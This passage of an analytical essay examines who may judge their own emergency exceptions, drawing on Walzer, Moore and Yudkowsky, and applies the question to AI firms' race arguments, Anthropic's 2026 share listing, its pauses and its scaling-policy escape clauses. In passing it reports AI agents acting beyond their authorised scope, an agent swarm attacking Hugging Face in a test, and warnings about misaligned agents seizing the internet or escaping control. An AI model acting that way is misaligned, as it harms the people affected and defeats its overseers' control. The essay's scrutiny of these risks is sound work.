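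The philosopher Coady (2004), in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, objects that Walzer's doctrine favours states. Walzer had argued that groups without a state can never justify terrorism, because it is unnecessary against a democracy and useless against a totalitarian government. Yet Walzer's own example of justified killing was an attack on the civilians of a totalitarian state, and he later allowed that a stateless group might be justified if it faced genocide. Coady asks why a rebel organisation fighting for its people, or even "huge corporations" on which many people's livelihoods depend, couldn't claim the same exception as a state. He doesn't recommend letting them. The doctrine is persuasive because supreme emergencies are supposed to be extremely rare, and they wouldn't seem rare if everyone could declare one.

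As Bertram reports, Coady noticed that Walzer made allowances for the uncertainty that government leaders face, but not for anyone else's. A government judging its own emergency therefore also faces a lower standard of proof.

Bertram thinks the only consistent options are to let everyone claim the exception or to let no one, and he and Coady would let no one. Primoratz proposes a much narrower exception for any people facing extermination or violent expulsion from its land. *Terrorism, supreme emergency and killing the innocent* (2009) likewise extends the exception to terrorism that would avert genocide or ethnic cleansing. Lund, in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011), defends Walzer's version and thinks it is already "tightly cabined".

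A narrower definition gives leaders less room to exaggerate, but they still decide whether their case fits it. Stephen Nathanson, another critic whom Primoratz discusses, points out that many Americans felt their civilization was in danger after the September 2001 attacks, and that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt the same about theirs. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule. That's true, but people who feel threatened are likely to misapply this one in favor of killing someone else's civilians.

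Even in the standard example, what the decision-makers knew is open to dispute. In *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*, Lowy reports Coady's view that British leaders in 1940 saw Hitler as a dangerous wrongdoer but didn't yet know that he planned genocide. If so, Walzer justified their decision with facts that emerged later. Lowy answers that the persecution of German Jews, including the attacks of November 1938, had already made the threat clear.

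Another defence, from the philosopher Brian Orend, is that countries in mortal danger act from something like animal terror, so their leaders do wrong but deserve to be excused. Primoratz finds this implausible for the bombing of Germany, because its planners met in committees and weighed their options. Leaders who have time for committee meetings may also have time to hear from someone with less at stake, though a wartime cabinet can't consult many outsiders.

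Unlike rebels and companies, a democratic government answers to a parliament and to voters, which makes it a somewhat more reliable judge. But this does little for fairness, because the people living in the bombed German cities couldn't vote in Britain.

### When the interested party is oneself

Suppose the contractor in the flood town knows all this. He inspects the riverbank and sincerely concludes that only demolition will save the town. But he knows he would profit if the town believed him, so he has to decide how far to trust his own judgment.

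In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody should ever break a rule that is both generally useful and generally observed. Moore judged acts by their consequences, so he accepted that a useful rule, such as the one against murder, could have justified exceptions. He thought such exceptions surely exist, but that "we can never know which those cases are". If keeping a rule does more good than breaking it in the great majority of cases, then breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong. A person who believes his case is an exception has only his own estimate of the consequences to set against that probability. His estimate is very uncertain, and it is usually biased because he wants something that he would get by breaking the rule. Even a justified breach also sets an example that encourages unjustified ones.

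In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about human evolution. He thinks people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the group when they are really helping themselves. People who run on this "corrupted hardware" shouldn't treat feeling righteous as good evidence that seizing power would help anyone. He proposes that humans follow rules that forbid murder, or cheating to gain power, *even for the good of the tribe*. He avoids saying "even when it seems good for the tribe" because people would answer that in their case it really is good for the tribe.

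Moore's argument applies to anyone who wants to break a useful rule, including the town engineer, who gains nothing by breaking it. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the direction of the bias. He imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. They would need a rule telling them to go ahead anyway, or they would stop breathing for fear of using someone else's oxygen. On this reasoning, the contractor should distrust his belief that the street must go, but would have much less reason to distrust a belief that sandbags would hold.

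(Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to well-designed AI systems, because he thinks corruption by power is a human adaptation that wouldn't appear in them by chance. This is debatable, since the people who build such systems have the bias themselves.)

One objection is that such rules forbid the right act in a true emergency. If the riverbank really is about to fail, a contractor who follows Moore will let the town drown. Yudkowsky keeps the rule even though he rejects the reply that humans can never be as certain as the people in philosophers' examples. He calls that reply "a dodge" because life can force such choices on people.

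McMahan gives a better answer when he discusses officials who refuse to torture someone and later learn that torture might have prevented a massacre. He says they did what they ought to have done given what they reasonably believed. In most situations that looked the same to them, torture would have been unnecessary or useless, and they were unlucky to be in one of the others. This is convincing when a real emergency looks just like a false one, but it doesn't help when the evidence is overwhelming and everyone can see water coming through the bank.

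Moore also neglects the size of the stakes. Suppose the contractor is right about one emergency in 20, and each demolition kills ten people who refuse to leave. Twenty demolitions would kill 200 people. The town is better off with a rule against demolition if the one real flood would have killed 100 people, but far better off following his advice if it would have killed 100,000. A high error rate therefore isn't enough to justify "never", although the contractor is also the person estimating how many would drown.

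A reasonable compromise is for him to treat his own conviction as he would the same claim from a rival who wanted the contract, by asking for measurements and having someone else check them. He can also offer to let another firm do the work, ideally before he inspects the bank, because giving up the fee later won't necessarily undo a belief that the fee helped to form. If his interest is in being proved right, he has no way to give it up.

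Sometimes he won't have time to consult anyone. Like Locke's traveller, he may then have to act on his own judgment and defend it to someone else afterwards. But he can ask the neighbours for a second opinion if he has time to negotiate a contract.

### What strict impartiality would cost

The legal scholar Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth". He thinks institutional designers should follow it only sometimes, because impartiality competes with other goods. Public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers. Vermeule's examples include legislators setting their own salaries and deciding whether to expel fellow members. Giving such decisions to an outside body would remove one bias, but would let that body threaten the legislature. Impartiality can also conflict with expertise and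 the ability to act quickly.

Sometimes no impartial judge exists. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes an American doctrine that lets judges hear a case in which almost every available judge has the same interest. Courts summarise it as "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". In *United States v. Will* (1980), for example, federal judges claimed that Congress had unlawfully cancelled their pay rises. Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had a stake in the outcome, so the Court heard the case. It ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute.

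People who declare an emergency can similarly argue that somebody has to decide and nobody else can. The legal doctrine applies only if no one else could hear the case, so the first thing to check is whether they looked for anyone else. They may also have prevented others from deciding by keeping the evidence secret.

A more serious problem is that disinterested judges often lack expertise, because the people who know most about a danger usually have a stake in it. Engineers who understand riverbanks tend to work for firms that repair or demolish things. Suppose the contractor raises a false alarm in 20% of safe cases, while a disinterested librarian does so in 40% because she knows nothing about soil. If both are equally good at spotting real danger, the contractor is the more reliable judge, though the less fair one. Courts deal with this by letting experts testify but leaving the verdict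 to others.

Vermeule is right that nobody should apply the maxim mechanically, but his argument gives less support to people who want to decide for themselves when they may override a moral constraint. Legislators vote on their pay in public, and voters can later remove them, but if someone misjudges an emergency and people die, no later vote can undo the deaths. His argument is also about how to design public institutions, and it doesn't justify private people appointing themselves as judges.

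### An interested claim can still be true

If a man who sells demolitions warns that a river will flood, his financial interest doesn't affect whether it will. Concluding that the river is safe because he stands to profit is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of its source.

Lowy's dispute with Coady shows how easily this happens in serious writing. Walzer distinguishes pre-emptive war, striking first against an imminent attack, from preventive war against a more distant danger. Coady finds the distinction useful, but suggests that it suffers from Walzer's wish to justify an Israeli attack on Egypt. Lowy replies that Coady has partisan views about Israel himself and presents them as common sense. Both may be right about the politics of the writer they criticize, but whether the distinction is sound depends on whether it matters morally that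 an attack is imminent.

A speaker's interest is more relevant when people have to take his word. If a contractor says he saw a crack below the waterline, his interest is a good reason to doubt him, but it hardly matters if he publishes a photograph that others can authenticate. People who demand an emergency exception on the basis of secret evidence are asking everyone to rely on their word, so their interests matter a great deal.

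Those who deny an emergency deserve the same scrutiny. A critic who has said for years that the contractor invents floods will look foolish if one arrives. A mayor may dismiss a flood warning because she has spent the flood budget on a stadium. Disqualifying the contractor and then trusting the critic or the mayor would replace one interested judge with another. Checking whether people with opposing interests agree is more useful. If the contractor and the critic both say that the riverbank is failing, the town should probably prepare to evacuate.

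### How far to discount a warning

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an interested person's warning should raise the probability of an emergency. Suppose that out of 1,000 situations that might be emergencies, 100 are and 900 are not. A contractor who wants the work announces an emergency in 95% of the real cases and 60% of the others. An inspector with nothing to gain also reports 95% of the real emergencies, but raises a false alarm in only 10% of the other cases.

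| | Contractor | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 95 | 95 |
| False warnings | 540 | 90 |
| Chance of an emergency after a warning | 15% | 51% |
| Chance of an emergency if they say there is none | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The contractor gives 635 warnings, of which only 95 are correct, so his warning raises the chance of a real emergency from 10% to 15%. The same warning from the inspector raises it to 51%. The two are equally good at noticing real emergencies, so the difference comes entirely from how often each warns when nothing is wrong.

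The contractor's warning is still some evidence. If the inspector confirms it, and her errors are independent of his, the chance that the danger is real is about 63%, compared with 51% on her word alone. The 15% chance on his word alone justifies sending her to look at the river, but not demolishing anyone's house.

People can also discount a self-interested warning too much. Suppose the contractor warns in 95% of cases whether or not there is an emergency. His warning is then no evidence either way, and the town should still put the chance of an emergency at 10%. The warning should lower that estimate only if he is more likely to give it when there is no emergency. This can be true of a warning backed only by his word, if he would produce measurements in a real emergency. Without some reason of this kind, concluding from a self-interested warning that there is no danger is the genetic fallacy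 again.

The percentages for real sources are much harder to find. A town that has recorded the contractor's last fifty warnings can estimate his false-alarm rate, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. The people choosing the rate also have interests, so the contractor will say he never raises a false alarm while his critic will say he always does. They should at least write down the rate they assume, so that others can see how much their conclusions depend on it.

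### Speaking against one's own interest

The table also shows why people give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest. The contractor's warning multiplies the odds of an emergency by only about 1.6, because he often gives one when nothing is wrong. If he instead says that sandbags will hold, his statement divides the odds by eight. He rarely says this in an emergency, and he has no financial reason to say it.

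A warning can also go against the speaker's interest. A developer who wants to build on the flood plain will try hard not to notice danger. Suppose he gives a warning in only 40% of real emergencies and in 2% of other cases. In the same 1,000 situations, he would give 40 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so when he gives a warning, the chance of a real emergency is 69%. That is higher than the figure for the impartial inspector, even though the developer misses most real emergencies and so can't be relied on to give warnings.

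American courts use the same idea. They normally exclude a statement made outside court when the speaker can't testify, but they may admit it if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have said it only if it were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rented car. Harris admitted he was carrying it and said it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker. Admitting to the cocaine was against Harris's interest, but blaming somebody more important could have earned him a lighter sentence.

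Other statements only seem to go against the speaker's interest. If the contractor says that sandbags will be enough, the town should check whether he also owns the company that makes them. A speaker may give up a small job now to earn trust for a much larger claim later. He may also know that nobody will act on his words, so he will lose nothing. Someone who publicly denounces his old employer may lose a pension but gain a book contract and new admirers.

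A company's warning that its own product is dangerous is ambiguous in the same way. It could frighten off customers, but it could also advertise how powerful the product is, or encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Before giving the warning extra weight, listeners should check what, if anything, the company gave up by speaking instead of staying silent.

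## AI firms' claims that building is urgent or inevitable

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its prospectus warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

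An engineer who gave a new dam a 10% chance of drowning everyone below it would have to stop building. The people who run frontier AI firms say that their case is different, because stopping would leave the public in more danger. Put together from several essays and statements, their argument goes like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever this firm does.
2. Others would build it less safely.
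3. A careful firm at the front lowers the total danger.
4. Firms and countries can't agree to hold back together.
5. So this firm may expose the public to risks that would otherwise be forbidden.

Leaders seldom spell out the fifth step, but they need it, because the public never agreed to the risk.

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". OpenAI said in 2025 that it wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI".

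For the third premise, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers, its rivals copy its good practices, and overall risk ends up lower than if the company didn't exist. Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

The fourth premise appears in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but since September he has asked the industry to slow down together.

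He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That is a serious promise, but Anthropic itself would judge whether AI can be built safely.

### What they stand to gain

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that it had since settled at around $1.3 trillion. The share offering was worth $81 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software developer who is very sceptical of the company.

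Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus. Its author is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion of this sum whether or not it uses the capacity. A firm with commitments that large will find it hard to conclude that it should stop developing new models, although it could still use a lot of the capacity to run its existing ones for customers.

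Another large commitment is to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts it at up to $120.5 billion. Musk publicly backed Amodei's September proposal to slow down, but it is hard to say whether a slowdown would serve his interests. It might help him as a competitor by letting him catch up, but hurt him as a supplier by shrinking his customer's business.

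The founders' stake is personal as well as financial. They started Anthropic on the theory that a careful company at the front would make AI safer. If that theory is wrong, they have spent years making the danger worse, which would be terrible to discover about their life's work. Under the prospectus, employees get special voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Someone who has pledged her shares can sincerely feel that she has no selfish interest in their price and still badly want it to rise.

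Mowshowitz explains that the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. This protects them from shareholders who put faster growth above everything else, but it also means no shareholder can overrule them if they have talked themselves into something.

### Would someone build it anyway?

"Inevitable" can mean that people will build very powerful AI eventually, that they will build it soon, or that they will build it on much the same schedule even if one firm stops. Only the last of these would help excuse a firm for building it now.

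There is decent evidence that powerful AI is coming soon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent nearly three months inside Anthropic in 2026. Tech Trenches reports that METR found AI's ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. This weakens the claim that powerful AI will come soon whatever Anthropic does, because Anthropic was apparently causing much of the speed-up.

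Amodei has a better argument for the claim in the last sense. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, a firm that quit would delay the technology by a few months at most, provided everyone else carried on as before.

The difficulty is whether everyone else would carry on if one firm stopped. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier. If each would stop provided the other did, each could truthfully say that its rival will build the technology anyway, but the claim would be false of the two together because each is the rival the other is talking about. The reasoning is just as circular with more firms and the Chinese government involved, although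 getting everyone to stop is then much harder.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who research the risks of technology, warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and can start the race it describes. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether the United States and China were really racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Even a mistaken fear can start a real weapons programme. Rotblat stopped believing in the threat of a German bomb too late to stop the Allied one.

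Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and says that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that technologies develop towards whatever makes money, and that laws change what makes money. I doubt that would be enough to prevent superintelligence permanently, but the firms' argument only works if delaying it is pointless.

That weaker claim also suits the firms, because lawmakers who believe it will argue about how to build superintelligence and not about whether to. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", but urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who agreed with the post's main point but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. An executive gives up very little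 by doubting that superintelligence is inevitable while his own company keeps building it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a smaller version of "if I don't, someone else will" in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, which seems to tell George to take the job and to weigh his deepest commitments like any other consideration.

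Even if George should take the job, his case favours taking part more than Anthropic's does. There is only one vacancy, so George keeps the zealot out by filling it, and he can then work slowly. Anthropic's founders didn't take anybody's place. OpenAI and Google carried on, and another company began competing with them for chips and researchers. Anthropic also can't work very slowly if it wants to stay at the front.

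Closing Anthropic now would be different from never having started it, because many of its staff and customers would probably go to rivals, some of which might take less care. Anthropic therefore has a better argument for continuing than it had for starting, but its founders created the situation that argument relies on.

### Whose hands are safest?

OpenAI's founders had the same worry about Google. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they believed in 2015 that a nonprofit could be trusted to build human-level AI more than a commercial laboratory could. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because its leaders never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. In both cases, people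 who distrusted the existing AI developers started another one.

Rival AI firms still disagree about who is dangerous. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that Altman worries about a few powerful players controlling AI, a remark that observers took as a reference to Amodei. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise says a future with widely distributed power is safer.

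If four firms each claim to be the safest one to build AI, at least three are wrong. Without other evidence, a listener should give any one of them at most a 25% chance of being right, however sincere its leaders sound. Amodei makes a weaker claim, that the world is safer with his firm in it than without it. This could be true of more than one firm, but judging it still requires knowing how the others behave.

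NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. The public record also doesn't clearly show which laboratories are safer. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei calls this a warning to everyone, and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

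The comparison with China is more plausible, because an authoritarian state could use powerful AI to watch and control its people. That is a reason to stay ahead of China, but a firm with a comfortable lead can do so without going as fast as possible. Amodei himself wrote in September that the United States could join a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. If he is right, fear of China can't justify refusing such a slowdown.

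### Does a careful leader make the others safer?

Amodei's evidence for the Race to the Top comes largely from recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about whatever it cares about, which could give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. The story also comes from the man it flatters. A public example fits the story better. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

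Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race on safety and a race to superintelligence. Whether the company helps depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and its example makes everyone careful enough to cut this to 15%. Suppose the extra competition also leaves less time for safety work. If that raises the risk by a third, it returns to 20% and Anthropic has made no difference. If it raises the risk by half, the chance of catastrophe is 22.5%. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people with the most information about them work at Anthropic.

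A footnote in Amodei's November essay weakens the case for leading. He says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, only less powerfully. A firm could therefore give up some of its influence to add less to the rush. Amodei may have good reasons to think this would be a bad trade, but leading also brings in the most revenue, so he should examine those reasons especially carefully.

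### Could they hold back together?

The fourth premise, like "nothing milder would" in the flood engineer's list, rules out milder options. If Anthropic cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, but a joint slowdown would have cut it to 5%, then building at full speed was not the lesser evil.

In their July statement, the employees say that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for joint restraint, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They don't claim that joint restraint is impossible. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. People that senior wouldn't ask for the tools if they thought joint restraint was hopeless.

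Governments gave AI firms some reason for pessimism in September. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Neither government is a neutral judge, since each hopes to gain power from AI and finds it convenient to blame the other. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

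Yet by the end of November the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and leading American firms had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. These are small steps, and neither makes anybody slow down. They do count against treating joint restraint as unavailable, especially when hardly anyone had seriously tried it. (Who might verify such an agreement is a separate problem.)

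A leading AI firm can gain whether or not restraint is possible. It can justify carrying on if restraint is impossible, and if restraint takes the form of expensive rules, a company with Anthropic's money can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. Karpf points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei, who runs it, asked for a slowdown.

Like the case for flattening the street, this argument needs all four of its premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give all four together a 24% chance. At 90% each, the combined chance would be 66%. The premises aren't independent, because if nobody can cooperate, somebody is likely to build, so the true figure could be higher.

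### Did the pauses cost enough to count?

AI firms sometimes halted work in 2026 because of danger, so they don't use danger only as an excuse to go faster. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to make them safer and more secure. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said the pause came at a "real competitive cost". The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

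Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models and was moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher that morning, a gain of around $90 billion on a value of $1.3 trillion. The rise should not be read as investors' judgment of the pause. As Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, and investors had already learned from the prospectus in October about a delay of more than a month.

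Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If its next model would raise revenue by a fifth, releasing it six weeks late would cost roughly $1.6 billion in sales, which is only around 0.1% of what the company is worth. The loss would be much larger if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there.

Some of the work also benefits Anthropic directly. Part of the purpose was to make the model's weights (its learned settings) harder to steal, which a company whose main asset is its models would want even if it cared nothing for the public. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve its model, since few customers want an agent that acts outside its instructions. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is probably a bigger sacrifice than starting a training run late.

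Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. The disclosure in the prospectus makes the claim a little more credible, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. An earlier delay looks like a bigger sacrifice. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead.

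The pauses are real statements against interest, but the firms gave up fairly little by making them. They are good evidence that leaders at both firms believe in some of the danger they describe, but weaker evidence that those leaders would accept a loss that threatened the company. The court in *Williamson* separated the damaging parts of a confession from the convenient ones, and readers should do the same with Amodei's essays. "Pausing altogether would be undesirable" gets no extra credibility from appearing on the same page as "We are delaying our next model", because only the delay is against Anthropic's interest.

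The employees who signed the letter gave up less. They kept their jobs and asked for the option to slow down, under a government programme that didn't exist.

### Inflating the danger, or gambling with it

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

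The British magazine Prospect complains that so few journalists asked where such claims came from. It argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and that people who promote AI and people who predict doom both end up advertising its power. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a similar complaint about who counted as an expert in the coverage. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules written for "a future fantasy" will not limit the power the industry already has.

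Anthropic's prospectus has been criticized both for overstating AI's dangers and for understating them. Some reporters considered its warnings of extinction among the wildest that any company had put in such a document. Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it said little about risks to anyone other than investors.

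Both charges could be true of the same firm. It could exaggerate how powerful its models will become, which impresses investors, and also how well it can control them, which reassures regulators. The critics have interests too, since Bender would be vindicated if the alarm turned out to be hype and Coxon if it turned out to be justified. But Coxon probably lost money by leaving a company two months before it listed its shares.

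Several kinds of evidence would help to tell which charge is closer to the truth:

| Evidence | If firms inflate the danger | If firms understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages and internal risk estimates | Calmer than their public statements | More worried than their public statements |
| Tests by outsiders with full access | Models are weaker than firms claim | Models are stronger, or harder to control, than firms claim |
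| Dated predictions | The capability arrives late or never | The capability arrives early |

Little of this evidence is available yet. METR's finding that progress had sped up counts against the idea that firms invented the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that extinction is likely. Hubinger's estimate gives some support to Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe. It shows that some insiders are sincere, which is consistent with Prospect's suspicion that the industry has come to believe its own myth.

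Share prices can't show how likely AI is to kill everyone, because investors have no financial reason to take that risk into account. As Mowshowitz remarks, Anthropic's stocks and bonds would perform identically if it happened. Insurers have a reason to estimate the risk of smaller disasters correctly, since they lose customers if they charge too much and lose money if they charge too little. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

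Amodei's one dated prediction came in September 2026, when he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If no such attack happens by September 2027, that alone won't prove him wrong, because he was describing what a swarm could do, and better safeguards might have stopped one. Outside testers would have to check whether the models of that time could do it with their safeguards switched off.

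## Emergency clauses in AI firms' own safety policies

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The company once made a more specific written promise. It has revised that promise repeatedly and publishes each version.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3, for example, if it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required its own protections. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" or delay the release of its models if they advanced faster than its protections, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

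These levels are safeguard thresholds, so Anthropic has to spend money or time when its own model crosses one. Anthropic's escape clause from these requirements came to depend on what its rivals' models could do. The firm therefore had a reason to conclude that rival models had reached a threshold before its own had.

### From rogue states to careless rivals

Anthropic's 2023 escape clause applied in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. If AI would help stop it, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". The company would act only in consultation with governments and would publish its case as far as possible. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a critique by the think tank IAPS, this was the only place where the policy mentioned communicating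 with governments.

That clause was fairly strict. As in the flood town, the danger had to be real and near, and breaking the rule had to help avert it. Anthropic also rejected the easier excuse that other firms were just as dangerous. It said in a footnote that it would ignore other companies' language models when measuring the danger of its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that if theirs posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

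A footnote in the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, covers the case where another AI developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and so puts the world at serious risk. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

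Under the 2023 clause, the firm would have loosened its rules to stop somebody from causing harm. Under the 2024 clause, it would loosen them because keeping them achieved little, and nobody had to show that breaking them would prevent any harm.

The trigger also became much more ordinary. A rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe would be extraordinary, but a competitor with weaker safeguards is to be expected in a competitive industry. Anthropic dropped its promise to consult governments before loosening its rules, although it added a separate promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than level 2 protections.

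Anthropic didn't mention the wider clause in the log of "most notable changes" at the end of the document. That may have been an oversight, since anyone who read the footnotes could find the clause, and Anthropic kept it in the May 2025 version. But according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

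### When one more unsafe model adds little

The 2024 clause relied on marginal risk, the danger one firm adds to what others already cause. Suppose terrorists want an AI model's help to make a virus, and one firm's model gives them a 5% chance of success. If a second firm removes its safeguards, the chance stays at 5%, because the terrorists need only one helpful model. The second firm can truthfully say its marginal risk is zero.

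A third and a fourth firm can then say the same and remove their safeguards too. The first firm then has no reason to repair its model, since the terrorists would just use another one. Each firm has reasoned correctly about its own contribution, but together they have made the danger much harder to remove. If the other three had kept their safeguards, repairing the first firm's model would have removed the danger.

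The argument works less well for dangers that add up. Suppose instead that each firm's model has an independent 2% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster. With four firms, the chance of at least one disaster is 7.8%, and with five it is 9.6%. The fifth firm adds 1.8 percentage points, nearly the 2 points it would add if it were the only AI firm. Anthropic's footnote did not distinguish between these kinds of danger, and applied to the threshold for AI that automates AI research as well as the one for weapons.

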